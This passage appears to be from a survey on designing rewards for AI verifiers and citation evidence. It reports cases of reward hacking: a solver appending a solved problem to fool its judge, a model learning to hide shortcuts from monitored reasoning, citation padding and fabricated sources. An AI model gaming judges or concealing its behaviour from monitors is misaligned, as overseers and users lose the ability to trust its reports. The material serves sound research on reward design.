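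Kong and colleagues then trained a checker of their own, starting from a model with 35 billion parameters. They added one ingredient at a time and tested each version on 94 proofs that it had not seen:

| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
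| Plus more annotated hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Plus repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Plus eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the reasons helped the checker reject more bad proofs, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verification had left the accuracy of the scores unchanged, possibly because Kong and colleagues' judge could see which errors the checker had missed. The gain of 4.8 percentage points is small, though, amounting to fewer than five of the 94 proofs. The largest single change came from about 1,200 repaired proofs, which offset the many bad ones in the training set, so a sensible mix of cases is still needed even with a good reward.

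The last row is also relevant to DeepSeek's labelling procedure. A single pass missed 23% of the invalid proofs, and 15% got past all eight passes. If the passes were independent, all eight would miss the same invalid proof only about once in 100,000 times. Most of the invalid proofs that got past one pass got past all eight, so repeated checks by one model are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent checks would be.

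### Marking a fault instead of describing it

For some material, a checker can mark where a fault is, and a simple rule can score the marked location. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to check whether a picture matches a written description. When a picture was faulty, the model either explained the fault in words or drew a box around it.

A small judge model compared the written explanations with a reference explanation. For the boxes, the reward was the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the model's is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the reward is 0.67.

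| Starting model | Before training | Trained with boxes | Trained with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier 7B | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.670 |

Boxes and explanations worked equally well on a benchmark of visual checks, and both gains in score were small. Scoring a box took 0.021 milliseconds, while scoring an explanation took 20.2 milliseconds, nearly a thousand times as long. Because scoring is only part of training, using boxes made each training step only about 21% shorter.

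Zhang and colleagues also argue that boxes prevent reward hacking, since there is no judge model to fool. But a scoring rule can have loopholes too. If the fault fills 40% of the picture, a box around the entire picture earns 0.40 without locating anything. Their results also don't show reward hacking in the explanations, because the models that wrote explanations did just as well on the benchmark. Whether a box is enough for a human reader depends on the fault. A box around a hand is enough if the hand has six fingers, but if a clock shows the wrong time for the scene, a reader who sees only a box may not know what to look for.

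Their second experiment changes how the two rewards are combined. In their first version, as at DeepSeek, the reward for evidence was multiplied by the reward for the verdict, so a model earned credit for its evidence only if its verdict was right. A weak model often gets the verdict wrong, so it rarely learns anything about locating faults. The researchers therefore copied every faulty picture. They rewarded the model for the verdict alone on the full set, and for the box alone on the copies. The benchmark scores rose again, from 0.661 to 0.668 and from 0.671 to 0.680.

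With separate rewards, a model can again earn full reward for a lucky verdict, and since only half of the pictures were faulty, guessing earns 0.5 on average. An improvement of less than one point, on fairly small models and on pictures, isn't a strong reason to stop multiplying rewards when the task is checking proofs. It does suggest teaching a weak checker to locate faults before making the reward for locating them depend on the verdict.

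### Does the judge need a judge?

Shao and colleagues argue that even if a model can't be trusted to check a proof, another model can review the faults it reports. They say that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one from scratch, and that language models need fewer examples to learn to do it.

The reply is convincing when the fault is in one place. In the trick proof that 2 = 1, finding the error means going through every line, but once somebody has pointed out that line 4 divides by *a* − *b*, and that *a* equals *b*, anyone can confirm it. Other faults take more work to confirm. If the checker says "the proof never deals with the case *n* = 2", the judge has to read the whole proof in case a later step covers it. If the checker says "the lemma in step 5 is false", the judge may need a counterexample that the checker did not supply. Confirming "no faults" is the same job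 as the original check, which may be why DeepSeek's meta-verifier doesn't attempt it.

A fault can also be real but unimportant. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of them, it treated something minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. A judge that confirms such an omission must still decide whether it matters, which takes nearly as much mathematical judgment as the first check.

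Measurements don't settle the question yet. Kong and colleagues' judge agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, but it was given the experts' notes, so the result shows that a model can compare two accounts of an error. DeepSeek's meta-verifier worked without such notes. Its rate of agreement with mathematicians would properly test the reply, but Shao and colleagues don't report it.

The model that writes the best proofs is not necessarily the best judge of them. Across 11 models and 31 shared problems, Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more bad ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation with overall checking ability was only 0.21, partly because some strong provers also rejected many good proofs. Developers should therefore test how well a model judges proofs before using it as a judge.

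Training makes a judge's errors more harmful, because the model being trained will learn to exploit them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit the scorer's regular quirks without reasoning any better. In an extreme case, Rahman and colleagues' solver learned to end its answer with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The judge graded the added problem and awarded a perfect 1.0, while accuracy on the real test problems fell to almost zero. A rule that allowed only one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the judge with programmed checks on each step, but this requires steps that a program can read, and ordinary proofs aren't written that way.

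The judge model also needs checking, and people ultimately have to do it, though they need not read everything. Mathematicians graded the analyses used to train DeepSeek's meta-verifier, and a developer can have experts keep grading a fresh random sample during training. If the model's reward rises but the experts' grades don't, the model has probably learned to get higher scores from the judge without producing better analyses. The sample should include analyses that found no faults, because checking only the reported faults won't reveal the missed ones.

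### Leaving private reasoning alone

Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. scored reasoning steps that were also the answer. Many current models instead reason privately before writing a reply. A developer who wants better evidence might be tempted to score both the reasoning and the reply, for example by penalizing a model whose private reasoning includes "I'll check ten of the 40 invoices and guess the rest".

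Google accidentally did something similar when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the training run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

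This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. The penalty taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts, so anyone monitoring the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse.

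The rewards for DeepSeek's checker avoid this because they apply to the analysis in its final response. If the checker invents a fault there, the meta-verifier can compare the claim with the proof, so the checker gains nothing by hiding its intention to invent it. In the invoice example, a developer can likewise compare the assistant's submitted record of what it examined with the log of the files it opened, and take away reward if they disagree. The judge doesn't need to see the assistant's private reasoning to do this, and it is safer to keep that reasoning hidden from the judge.

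Private reasoning may improve without any direct reward. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a checker only for predicting whether a solution is correct, and reports that this improves the checker's step-by-step checking. The argument is that a checker that judges the steps accurately while thinking will predict the outcome correctly more often. This holds only when the outcome depends on the steps and the checker can't predict it without them. ARBITER's verdict-only run did not meet the second condition, since a model could do well by rejecting every program without reading it.

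## Rewarding quotations and citations

When someone asks an assistant whether a statement about the world is true, the evidence is usually a source, such as a web page or a scientific paper. A program can test some of this evidence, as it could ARBITER's counterexamples, but a judge has to assess the rest.

Suppose a guidebook says that a bridge was the longest in the country when it opened in 1931, and a traveller asks an assistant to check. The assistant replies that the guidebook is right and quotes a local history site: "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1931." The quotation is real and supports the date, but it doesn't mention the bridge's length, so it gives the traveller little reason to accept the verdict.

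A developer who wants to reward citations therefore has four questions to consider:

| Question | Who can answer it | How a reply about the bridge could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A program | The link leads nowhere |
| Does the quotation occur in the source? | A program | The page says 1932 |
| Does the source support the claim? | A judge | The sentence is about another bridge |
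| Does the claim bear on the verdict? | A judge, sometimes with help from a program | The date is right, but nothing shows that the bridge was the longest |

### Counting a verdict only with its evidence

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) made evidence part of the score. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims from facts in Wikipedia, altering many of them, for example by swapping one name for another. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information, and recorded the sentences that supported or refuted it.

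A system that calls a claim supported or refuted gets credit only if it also returns a complete set of evidence. For example, to support the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county, it must return one sentence showing that the riots took place in Los Angeles County and another showing that this county has the most people. The researchers' best system chose the right label for 50.91% of the claims, but its score fell to 31.87% when it also had to return the right evidence.

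The rule required no evidence for the label "not enough information". A third of the test claims had that label, so a system that gave it to every claim would have scored 33%, slightly more than the best system. ARBITER's reward for accepting a program also requires no evidence.

FEVER also shows how hard it can be to define support. Thorne and colleagues told annotators that Wikipedia's description of Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can be a citizen of both countries. A developer has to give a judge model similar instructions, or it may fill gaps in the evidence with its own assumptions.

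The recorded evidence was incomplete too. The regular annotators had recorded only 72% of the evidence sentences that expert annotators found when they searched all of Wikipedia without a suggested time limit. A system could therefore cite a good sentence and get no credit. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a later competition whose organizers had people review the new evidence that competing systems found and added it to the test set. During training, a judge model can assess such evidence directly.

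### Training models to quote their sources

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could cite a passage by issuing the command "Quote" followed by the passage's text. The browser saved the passage as a reference only if it found those words on the open page, so every reference was a real quotation.

People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers with references, which let them judge accuracy without researching each question themselves. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these preferences, and the best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by humans using the same browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit, although the researchers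 removed the references for the Reddit comparison.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, examined more directly whether a quotation supports an answer. Their DeepMind model, GopherCite, gave an answer and one quotation. While it wrote the quotation, software allowed only words that continued an exact passage from the source. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true. The reward model received the same quotation as the raters, without the rest of the page.

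Reinforcement learning raised the share of plausible and supported answers from 50% to 61% on short factual questions, and from 36% to 46% on questions that asked for an explanation. Generating many answers and choosing the best with the reward model helped more, raising the shares to 80% and 67% respectively. When the system also declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward model scores, the shares rose to 90% and 80%.

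But a supported answer could still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. On a set of questions that invite such mistakes, people rated 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% both true and informative, compared with 21% for the original model, which gave no quotations.

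Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a model to quote evidence can encourage false answers. Few pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings, so the false answer may be easier to support with a quotation than the true one. An assistant trained this way to check claims could learn to avoid correct verdicts for which it has no quotation.

A quotation can also be accurate but selective. A study may look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other teams failed to repeat its result. The researchers suggest having a second model search for quotations that contradict the claim. This could also help with claims that no short quotation is likely to prove, such as "no US president was ever an AI researcher". If the second model searches thoroughly and finds no exception, the reader has some reason to believe the claim.

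### How often citations supported their claims

By early 2023, several search products wrote answers with citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four of them (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) on 1,450 queries each. Annotators checked the answers against the cited pages and measured:

- citation recall, the share of sentences about the world that their citations fully supported
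- citation precision, the share of citations that supported the sentence they were attached to.

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has two citations that each prove it, the second has one citation to an irrelevant page, and the third has none. Recall is one out of three sentences, and precision is two out of three citations. If a sentence says that cycling helps the heart and lowers cholesterol, and a different source covers each half, both citations count towards precision because together they prove the whole sentence.

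On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, which is a particular problem if citations make readers more trusting. Liu and colleagues think one reason is that some products copied or closely paraphrased the cited pages, which made the citations accurate but often filled the answer with material the user hadn't asked for.

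These figures describe products from early 2023, so they are a poor guide to current ones. Newer results for research agents, which search many sources before answering, still show gaps in citations. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026; a different Shao from the one at DeepSeek) reports that none of the earlier open research agents it compared gave citations. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that all three versions of its agent had solved. Each question involved about ten facts, and the pages the agents cited supported only five to seven of them. These studies measure different things from the 2023 audit, so they don't show how much the search products have improved.

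### Checking the source and the wording

A program can check that a source exists by looking up its identifier. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a training reward on this kind of check. They took a passage from a scientific paper, hid a citation, and gave a small model five actions to find the missing source in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers. The model could choose only papers that its searches had returned, so it could not invent one. It earned a reward of 1 if its choice matched the original citation and 0 otherwise.

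After training on 350 passages, the model found the right paper for 59.8% of 299 newer passages, up from 49.4%. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.0% without this training. The reward needs no judge, but it counts only the paper the original author cited as correct. Another paper might support the passage just as well, and the cited paper might not support it.

Checking a quotation sounds even simpler, but Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026), in *TenetBench*, show what can go wrong. Their benchmark tests whether AI models will help professionals, such as notaries and doctors, break their own codes of ethics. A judge model reads a rule and an answer, and when it finds a violation it quotes the relevant words from the answer. The researchers searched for these quotations in 1,343 cases involving rules that prohibit something:

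| Result | Quotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 837 | 62.3% |
| Present, but copied without formatting symbols | 288 | 21.4% |
| Shortened or reordered | 133 | 9.9% |
| Not in the answer | 85 | 6.3% |

Ignoring formatting and counting partial matches raised the success rate from 62.3% to 93.7%, still just below the researchers' 95% target.

A strict matching rule would have rejected 506 of these quotations, but only 85 of them were missing from the answer. If a developer used that rule as a reward, five out of six penalties would be for details such as a missing asterisk or a shortened phrase. Removing formatting from both texts before comparing them would fix 288 of these cases at little risk.

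Accepting partial matches is riskier than requiring exact ones. A lenient rule could accept "the tenant may keep a dog" as a quotation of "the tenant may not keep a dog", because only one word is missing. An exact match can also mislead, since the same words appear in "the tenant may keep a dog only with written consent". The assistant should therefore quote whole sentences, and the reader should be able to open the passage around them.

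A developer can also avoid most of this matching by using software to guarantee exact wording, which is simpler than training the model to quote exactly. GopherCite's software and VeriTrail's sentence IDs both prevented inexact quotations. Even without restrictions, GopherCite's largest version copied perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training on examples.

An exact quotation doesn't show that the judge applied the rule it was given. Anichkov and colleagues tested this by changing the rule in 300 cases where the judge had found a violation. When they substituted a rule from another profession, the judge no longer found a violation in 91.3% of the cases. With another rule from the same code, the figure was 68.7%, partly because some of the substituted rules also applied. A developer could test an assistant's use of sources the same way, by replacing a page it relied on with an unrelated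 one and checking whether its verdict changes.

### A reward for valid links, recall and precision

Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu, a model with eight billion parameters that writes long research reports and cites passages from its search results. One part of its training was this citation reward:

0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × valid links.

"Valid links" is the share of cited passage numbers that match a stored passage. The rest of the reward needs a judge model. Software joins all the passages cited for a claim into one text, and the judge makes two decisions about it:

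- Recall, *r*, is 1 if the text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't.
- Precision, *p*, is 1 if the text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't.

The F1 for the claim is 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0. If a claim has no citation, *p* is 1, and *r* is 1 only if the judge decides that the claim doesn't need one.

Here are the rewards for a report with a single claim that needs a citation:

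| Citations | Valid links | *r* | *p* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that supports the claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus two irrelevant ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus two invented numbers | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| One that partly supports the claim | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| One that is irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding two irrelevant citations probably wouldn't lower the reward. The joined text would still support the claim because it contains the supporting passage, and a judge would probably call it relevant. A stricter judge could call it irrelevant, which would cut the reward to 0.40. Under the 2023 audit's definition, which scores each citation separately, precision would be 1/3 and F1 would be 0.5. Using that F1 in DR Tulu's formula would lower the reward to 0.70. That seems fairer, since the reader has to read three passages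 instead of one.

Because the reward adds its two parts, any link that exists also earns 0.40, even if it has nothing to do with the claim. If the developer multiplied the parts, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded reports of faults in proofs, an irrelevant link would earn nothing.

It isn't clear that the citation reward helped DR Tulu. Shao and colleagues split one training run into two branches, one with the reward and one without, and the two performed comparably. The model had already learned how to cite from GPT-5's example reports, and most of its reward came from a judge that scored each report against a list of criteria. Some of those criteria penalized bad habits that appeared during training, such as copying search results word for word to raise citation precision. Some of the 2023 search products also got accurate citations by copying.

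Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, also make citation quality a minor part of the reward. Its weight is 0.2, the same as for following the required format, compared with 0.5 for the content of the report and 0.1 for the use of search tools. They collect evidence first, then use it to write both the question and the criteria for scoring an answer. Every factual criterion therefore has a known source and should be something the question asks for, so much of the work of deciding which claims are relevant happens before training.

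### Requiring a chain of evidence to the answer

Zhang and colleagues check whether the evidence leads to the answer. They trained agents on questions that require several steps, such as: "In which town was the architect born who designed the library where the composer of a certain opera worked?" Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, first has a language model break each question into facts with blanks for the unknown names. This question has four:

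1. [Composer] wrote the opera.
2. [Composer] worked at [library].
3. [Architect] designed [library].
4. [Architect] was born in [town].

A judge model checks whether the agent's answer names the person, place or thing in every blank, then whether the pages the agent cited support each completed fact. The scorer then counts only the facts it can reach by starting at the answer and following the names from one supported fact to the next.

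If the agent names everything but its pages support only facts 1, 3 and 4, the scorer can go from the town to the architect and then to the library. Nothing supports fact 2, so it can't continue to the composer. Fact 1 then doesn't count, even though it has a good source, and the evidence score is 2/4, or 0.5. Once the judge has checked the names and whether the pages support each fact, an ordinary program can follow the chain.

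The agent makes eight attempts at each question. With an evidence weight of 0.3, the reward for an attempt is

0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (evidence score / best evidence score among the eight),

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, as much evidence as the best attempt | 1.00 |
| Right answer, half as much evidence as the best attempt | 0.85 |
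| Right answer, no evidence | 0.70 |
| Wrong answer, any evidence | 0 |

The evidence score is relative, so an attempt that supports only two facts out of ten can still earn 1.00 if its answer is right and no other attempt does better.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a reward for the answer alone, using models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The agents trained with a limit of 64,000 tokens per question, and the researchers also tested them with 128,000. These are the average accuracies on four benchmarks:

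| Model and limit | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the answer only | Reward for the answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 64,000 tokens | 22.8% | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| 4 billion, 128,000 tokens | 30.3% | 28.7% | 36.6% |
| 30 billion, 64,000 tokens | 29.3% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| 30 billion, 128,000 tokens | 37.6% | 37.0% | 43.0% |

With the longer limit, the agents rewarded only for answers did slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. They had learned to guess from the last few clues in a question without checking the rest. The reward for evidence encouraged the other agents to keep searching, so they gave more correct answers as well as better evidence.

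The evidence improved less. On the questions that all three versions of the 30-billion-parameter model solved, the number of facts connected to the answer fell from 4.5 to 4.0 with the answer-only reward and rose to 5.2 with the evidence reward. Even then, about half of the ten facts were missing from the chain. The judge agreed with people on 95.1% of 164 decisions about support, but these decisions came from only ten of the agent's attempts.

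The researchers also removed or changed parts of the reward for the smaller model and tested it with the longer limit:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full version | 36.6% |
| Without the check for names | 34.3% |
| Without the chain to the answer | 31.9% |
| Answer only | 28.7% |
| Evidence also earns reward when the answer is wrong | 27.1% |

Without the chain, agents learned to collect facts that fit individual clues but were unrelated to the answer. Rewarding evidence for wrong answers was even more harmful, because when few attempts were right, training reinforced wrong ones that had good evidence. For example, a wrong answer about the architect's birthplace can come with convincing sources about the wrong architect. OmniVerifier-M1 had found a small benefit from rewarding the location of a fault separately from the verdict, but in that work the locations of the faults were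 known.

The evidence weight also needs tuning. Of the values tried, 0.3 gave the highest average accuracy, compared with 30.8% at 0.1 and 32.4% at 0.5. A larger weight seemed to distract the agent from finding the right answer.

The scorer reads at most 20 cited pages per answer, to stop agents from citing huge numbers of pages. The trained agent cited 4.3 pages on average, so it could have added 15 irrelevant ones without reaching the limit or losing reward. The judge also pools the text from all the cited pages, so it doesn't check that each fact is cited to the right page. Pooling may be enough to train an agent to search thoroughly, but a reader would still have to work out which page supports which fact.

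A developer would need to change this reward before using it for verification requests, because a yes-or-no verdict is easier to guess than the name of a town. If half the claims were true, a model that guessed and gave no evidence would earn 0.35 on average. A developer could prevent this by giving no credit for a verdict without evidence, as FEVER did for claims that were supported or refuted. Unlike FEVER, the reward should also give no credit for a verdict of "not enough information" unless the assistant returns a record of its searches that matches its search tool's log.

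## Detecting padded and invented evidence

Once evidence earns reward, a model can raise its reward by adding more of it, whether or not the additions help the reader. *Padding* is any entry that makes evidence look fuller without helping anyone test the verdict. When an assistant checks a lease against the emails that set its terms, padding could take these forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated findings | The 90-day notice period, reported three times in different words |
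| Trivial findings | "Clause 4 uses both 'flat' and 'apartment'" |
| Irrelevant citations | A link to a general guide to renting, next to a claim about the deposit |
| Invented sources | A quotation from an email that nobody sent |
| Long lists of checks | "Checked margins, fonts, headings, page numbers..." |

OpenAI's code critics produced more nitpicks as their critiques grew longer, and DeepSeek's first reward for proof checkers gave full credit for invented faults. A judge model that only counts or skims the entries in a list of evidence can't tell whether a longer list provides more support.

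### Why padding pays

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers intended. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a reward reduces many things people care about to one number. Some surface features, such as length, tend to go with high scores, and a model can usually produce them more easily than it can improve its answer.

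Suppose a reward measures only citation recall, and an assistant has no good source for one claim. If each page it cites from its search results has a 10% chance of supporting the claim, citing ten pages gives a 65% chance that at least one does. The reward doesn't penalize useless citations, so the assistant can always increase its expected reward by adding more.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions and scored its answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model marks as met or not met. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original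 on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to confirm that a statement was true or that something was absent. The researchers note that they found a correlation and haven't shown that this imbalance caused the decline. Still, a rubric for checking leases could easily have the same flaw if it gave points for citing clauses, explaining findings and listing checks, but deducted none for pointless findings.

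A weak judge makes the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that all three larger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during the medical run. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for something the answer never stated, or accepted text on roughly the right topic. A judge that accepts text for being on topic would also accept a citation to a page that is about the right bridge but doesn't support the claim.

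### Did training teach models to invent sources?

A model may invent a source because it doesn't know a real one. It may also have learned to invent sources because its training rewarded answers that looked well sourced without anyone checking them. Naboulsi (2026) investigated the second explanation in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered study (the hypotheses and planned analysis were recorded before any model answered a question).

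The study used 900 questions about US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but rarely cited ones, and a third had none, so any citation given for that last group had to be invented. Naboulsi put the questions to 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from three families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each family had a *base* model, which had learned only to predict text, and three *post-trained* versions from the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers.

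These are the estimated shares of answers with at least one fabricated citation:

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 9.04% | 34.18% |
| The question and a request for at least two citations | 0.77% | 73.70% |

Asking for citations lowered the rate by 8.3 percentage points in base models and raised it by 39.5 points in post-trained ones. Longer answers explain only part of the rise. When the prompt asked post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources, the rate was about 45%, 28 points lower than when it asked for citations.

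When the prompt asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped giving any; they were not more careful. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, but the difference between base and post-trained models was still 41.5 points across all 15 checkpoints.

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and journals looked. It had no information about whether a source existed. In pairs from a model family it was not trained on, it ranked the post-trained answer higher 86% of the time. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the ranking depended mainly on quantity. The preference model was trained on equal numbers of base and post-trained answers, so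 this result mostly shows that the two can be distinguished by citation count. A real judge model might weigh citation counts differently.

The study's main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi expected that if training rewarded fabrication, post-training would increase it most on questions with obscure sources, where the incentive to invent one is strongest. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. With 12 checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15, the chance was 83%, and the effect still didn't appear.

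Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking, but that this is unproven. Another possible explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions, so a model that knows no suitable source may invent two because the user asked for two. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes. There is some reason to doubt that reward is the main cause, because most of the increase in fabrication had appeared after the first stage of post-training, when a model imitates example answers and receives no reward.

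The rates are approximate because a judge model with web search decided which citations were fabricated, and it caught 78% of the fabricated ones in a sample that Naboulsi checked by hand. The models tested were also much smaller than today's leading assistants and had no search tools. But whatever the cause, a reward that counts citations without checking them favours a model that invents more of them.

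### Six tests for padding

A developer can look for padding with this procedure:

1. Resolve every source, which means looking it up and opening it.
2. Merge duplicates.
3. Remove each entry and see whether the support weakens.
4. Swap the evidence and see whether the verdict follows.
5. Count the findings on items with no known errors.
6. Compare the checks the assistant reports with the log of the tools it used.

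Resolving a source is hard because a database may not include it. In Naboulsi's study, database searches alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of 50 citations. Adding the judge with web search raised agreement to 96%, but 88% of the citations were real, so a judge that called every citation real would have scored nearly as well. The databases also confirmed incorrect citations. Of 20 citations they had confirmed, only 12 were correct.

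A judge that searches for a citation should therefore label it "real", "invented" or "unverified". In one batch of 188 citations that the judge couldn't verify, it reported in 45 cases that a website had refused access. If a developer penalized unverified sources as heavily as invented ones, an assistant might learn to avoid good sources behind paywalls. The developer also needs a rule for citations that are partly wrong. Naboulsi counted a real paper with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated.

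When merging duplicates, the developer should look for entries that share a cause as well as those that share wording. If a wrong exchange rate affects five rows of a ledger, the assistant should report one finding with five locations, since the bookkeeper needs all five to correct the ledger. Two news sites that reprint the same press release count as one source.

The removal test asks whether an entry contributes anything. Suppose an assistant gives four sources for the claim that a bridge was the longest in its country when it opened:

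- Source A gives the bridge's length as 620 metres.
- Source B lists the country's other bridges at the time, the longest of which was 540 metres.
- Source C is a newspaper report that calls it the country's longest bridge.
- Source D describes the colour of its paint.

A scorer that removes one source at a time from the full set would mark all four as unnecessary. Removing A or B leaves C, which supports the claim alone. Removing C leaves A and B, which support it together, and removing D changes nothing. The scorer should instead look for the smallest sets that support the claim, which are A with B, and C alone. Only D belongs to neither set, so it looks like padding. C gives the reader a useful independent check, so it should not lose reward just because A and B are enough.

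Four sources make 15 possible sets to test, but 12 make 4,095. A developer could test every set for short replies and a sample of sets for longer ones. The judge also has to be consistent, or random changes in its verdicts will look like changes in support.

### Twelve citations for four claims

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to check four claims in a guidebook, and the assistant returns 12 citations with its verdicts. A scorer applies the first three tests:

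| Test | Citations that fail | Citations left |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve each source | 2 don't exist | 10 |
| Merge duplicates | 3 are repeats | 7 |
| Remove each entry | 3 don't support a claim | 4 |

Each of the four remaining citations supports a different claim. Recall is four out of four claims, or 100%, while precision is four out of 12 citations, or 33%. A reward based on recall alone would give full marks to both this reply and one with only the four good citations, although this one gives the traveller three times as many sources to open. F1 would be 0.50 for the padded reply and 1.00 for the short one.

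Precision depends on how the scorer treats the repeats. If they duplicate good citations and the scorer counts each one as support, precision rises to 7/12, or 58%. If the scorer deletes them before calculating, precision is 4/9, or 44%, and the model can repeat itself without lowering its score. The scorer should keep the repeats in the total but give them no credit, so that precision is 4/12, or 33%, and every extra repeat lowers it.

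### Testing whether the evidence affects the verdict

An assistant could guess a verdict and then collect sources that agree with it. The swap test can expose this. In the bridge example, a developer could remove the newspaper report and change the length in source A from 620 metres to 420, so that another bridge would be longer. An assistant that relies on its sources should then reject the claim. If it still calls the claim true and cites the altered page, that page probably had no influence on the verdict.

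*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) used claims and evidence from FEVER, keeping each claim the same but swapping its evidence. A simple classifier attached to the small language model GPT-2 then gave each claim one of FEVER's three labels. It chose the label that matched the new evidence about 46% of the time, the old label about 23% of the time, and presumably the third label in the remaining cases.

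These figures come from a classifier given GPT-2's internal representation of the evidence, so they don't measure how often an assistant's written verdict would follow a swap. They also depend heavily on the classifier's input. In another run, with a small model trained from scratch, a classifier given only the evidence followed the swap 39% of the time, while one also given the claim followed it 97% of the time.

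Sometimes an assistant should ignore swapped evidence. If its training data included the real length of a famous bridge, it may have good reason to reject a page that gives a different length. Developers can avoid this problem by testing with private or invented documents, such as a lease and emails, about which the assistant has no outside knowledge.

Items with no planted error show how much an assistant reports when there is nothing to find. Suppose it averages 4.1 findings on leases with one planted error and 3.2 on leases without one. Most of its findings on the leases with an error are then probably padding too. People should still check a sample of the findings on the other leases, since some may be real faults.

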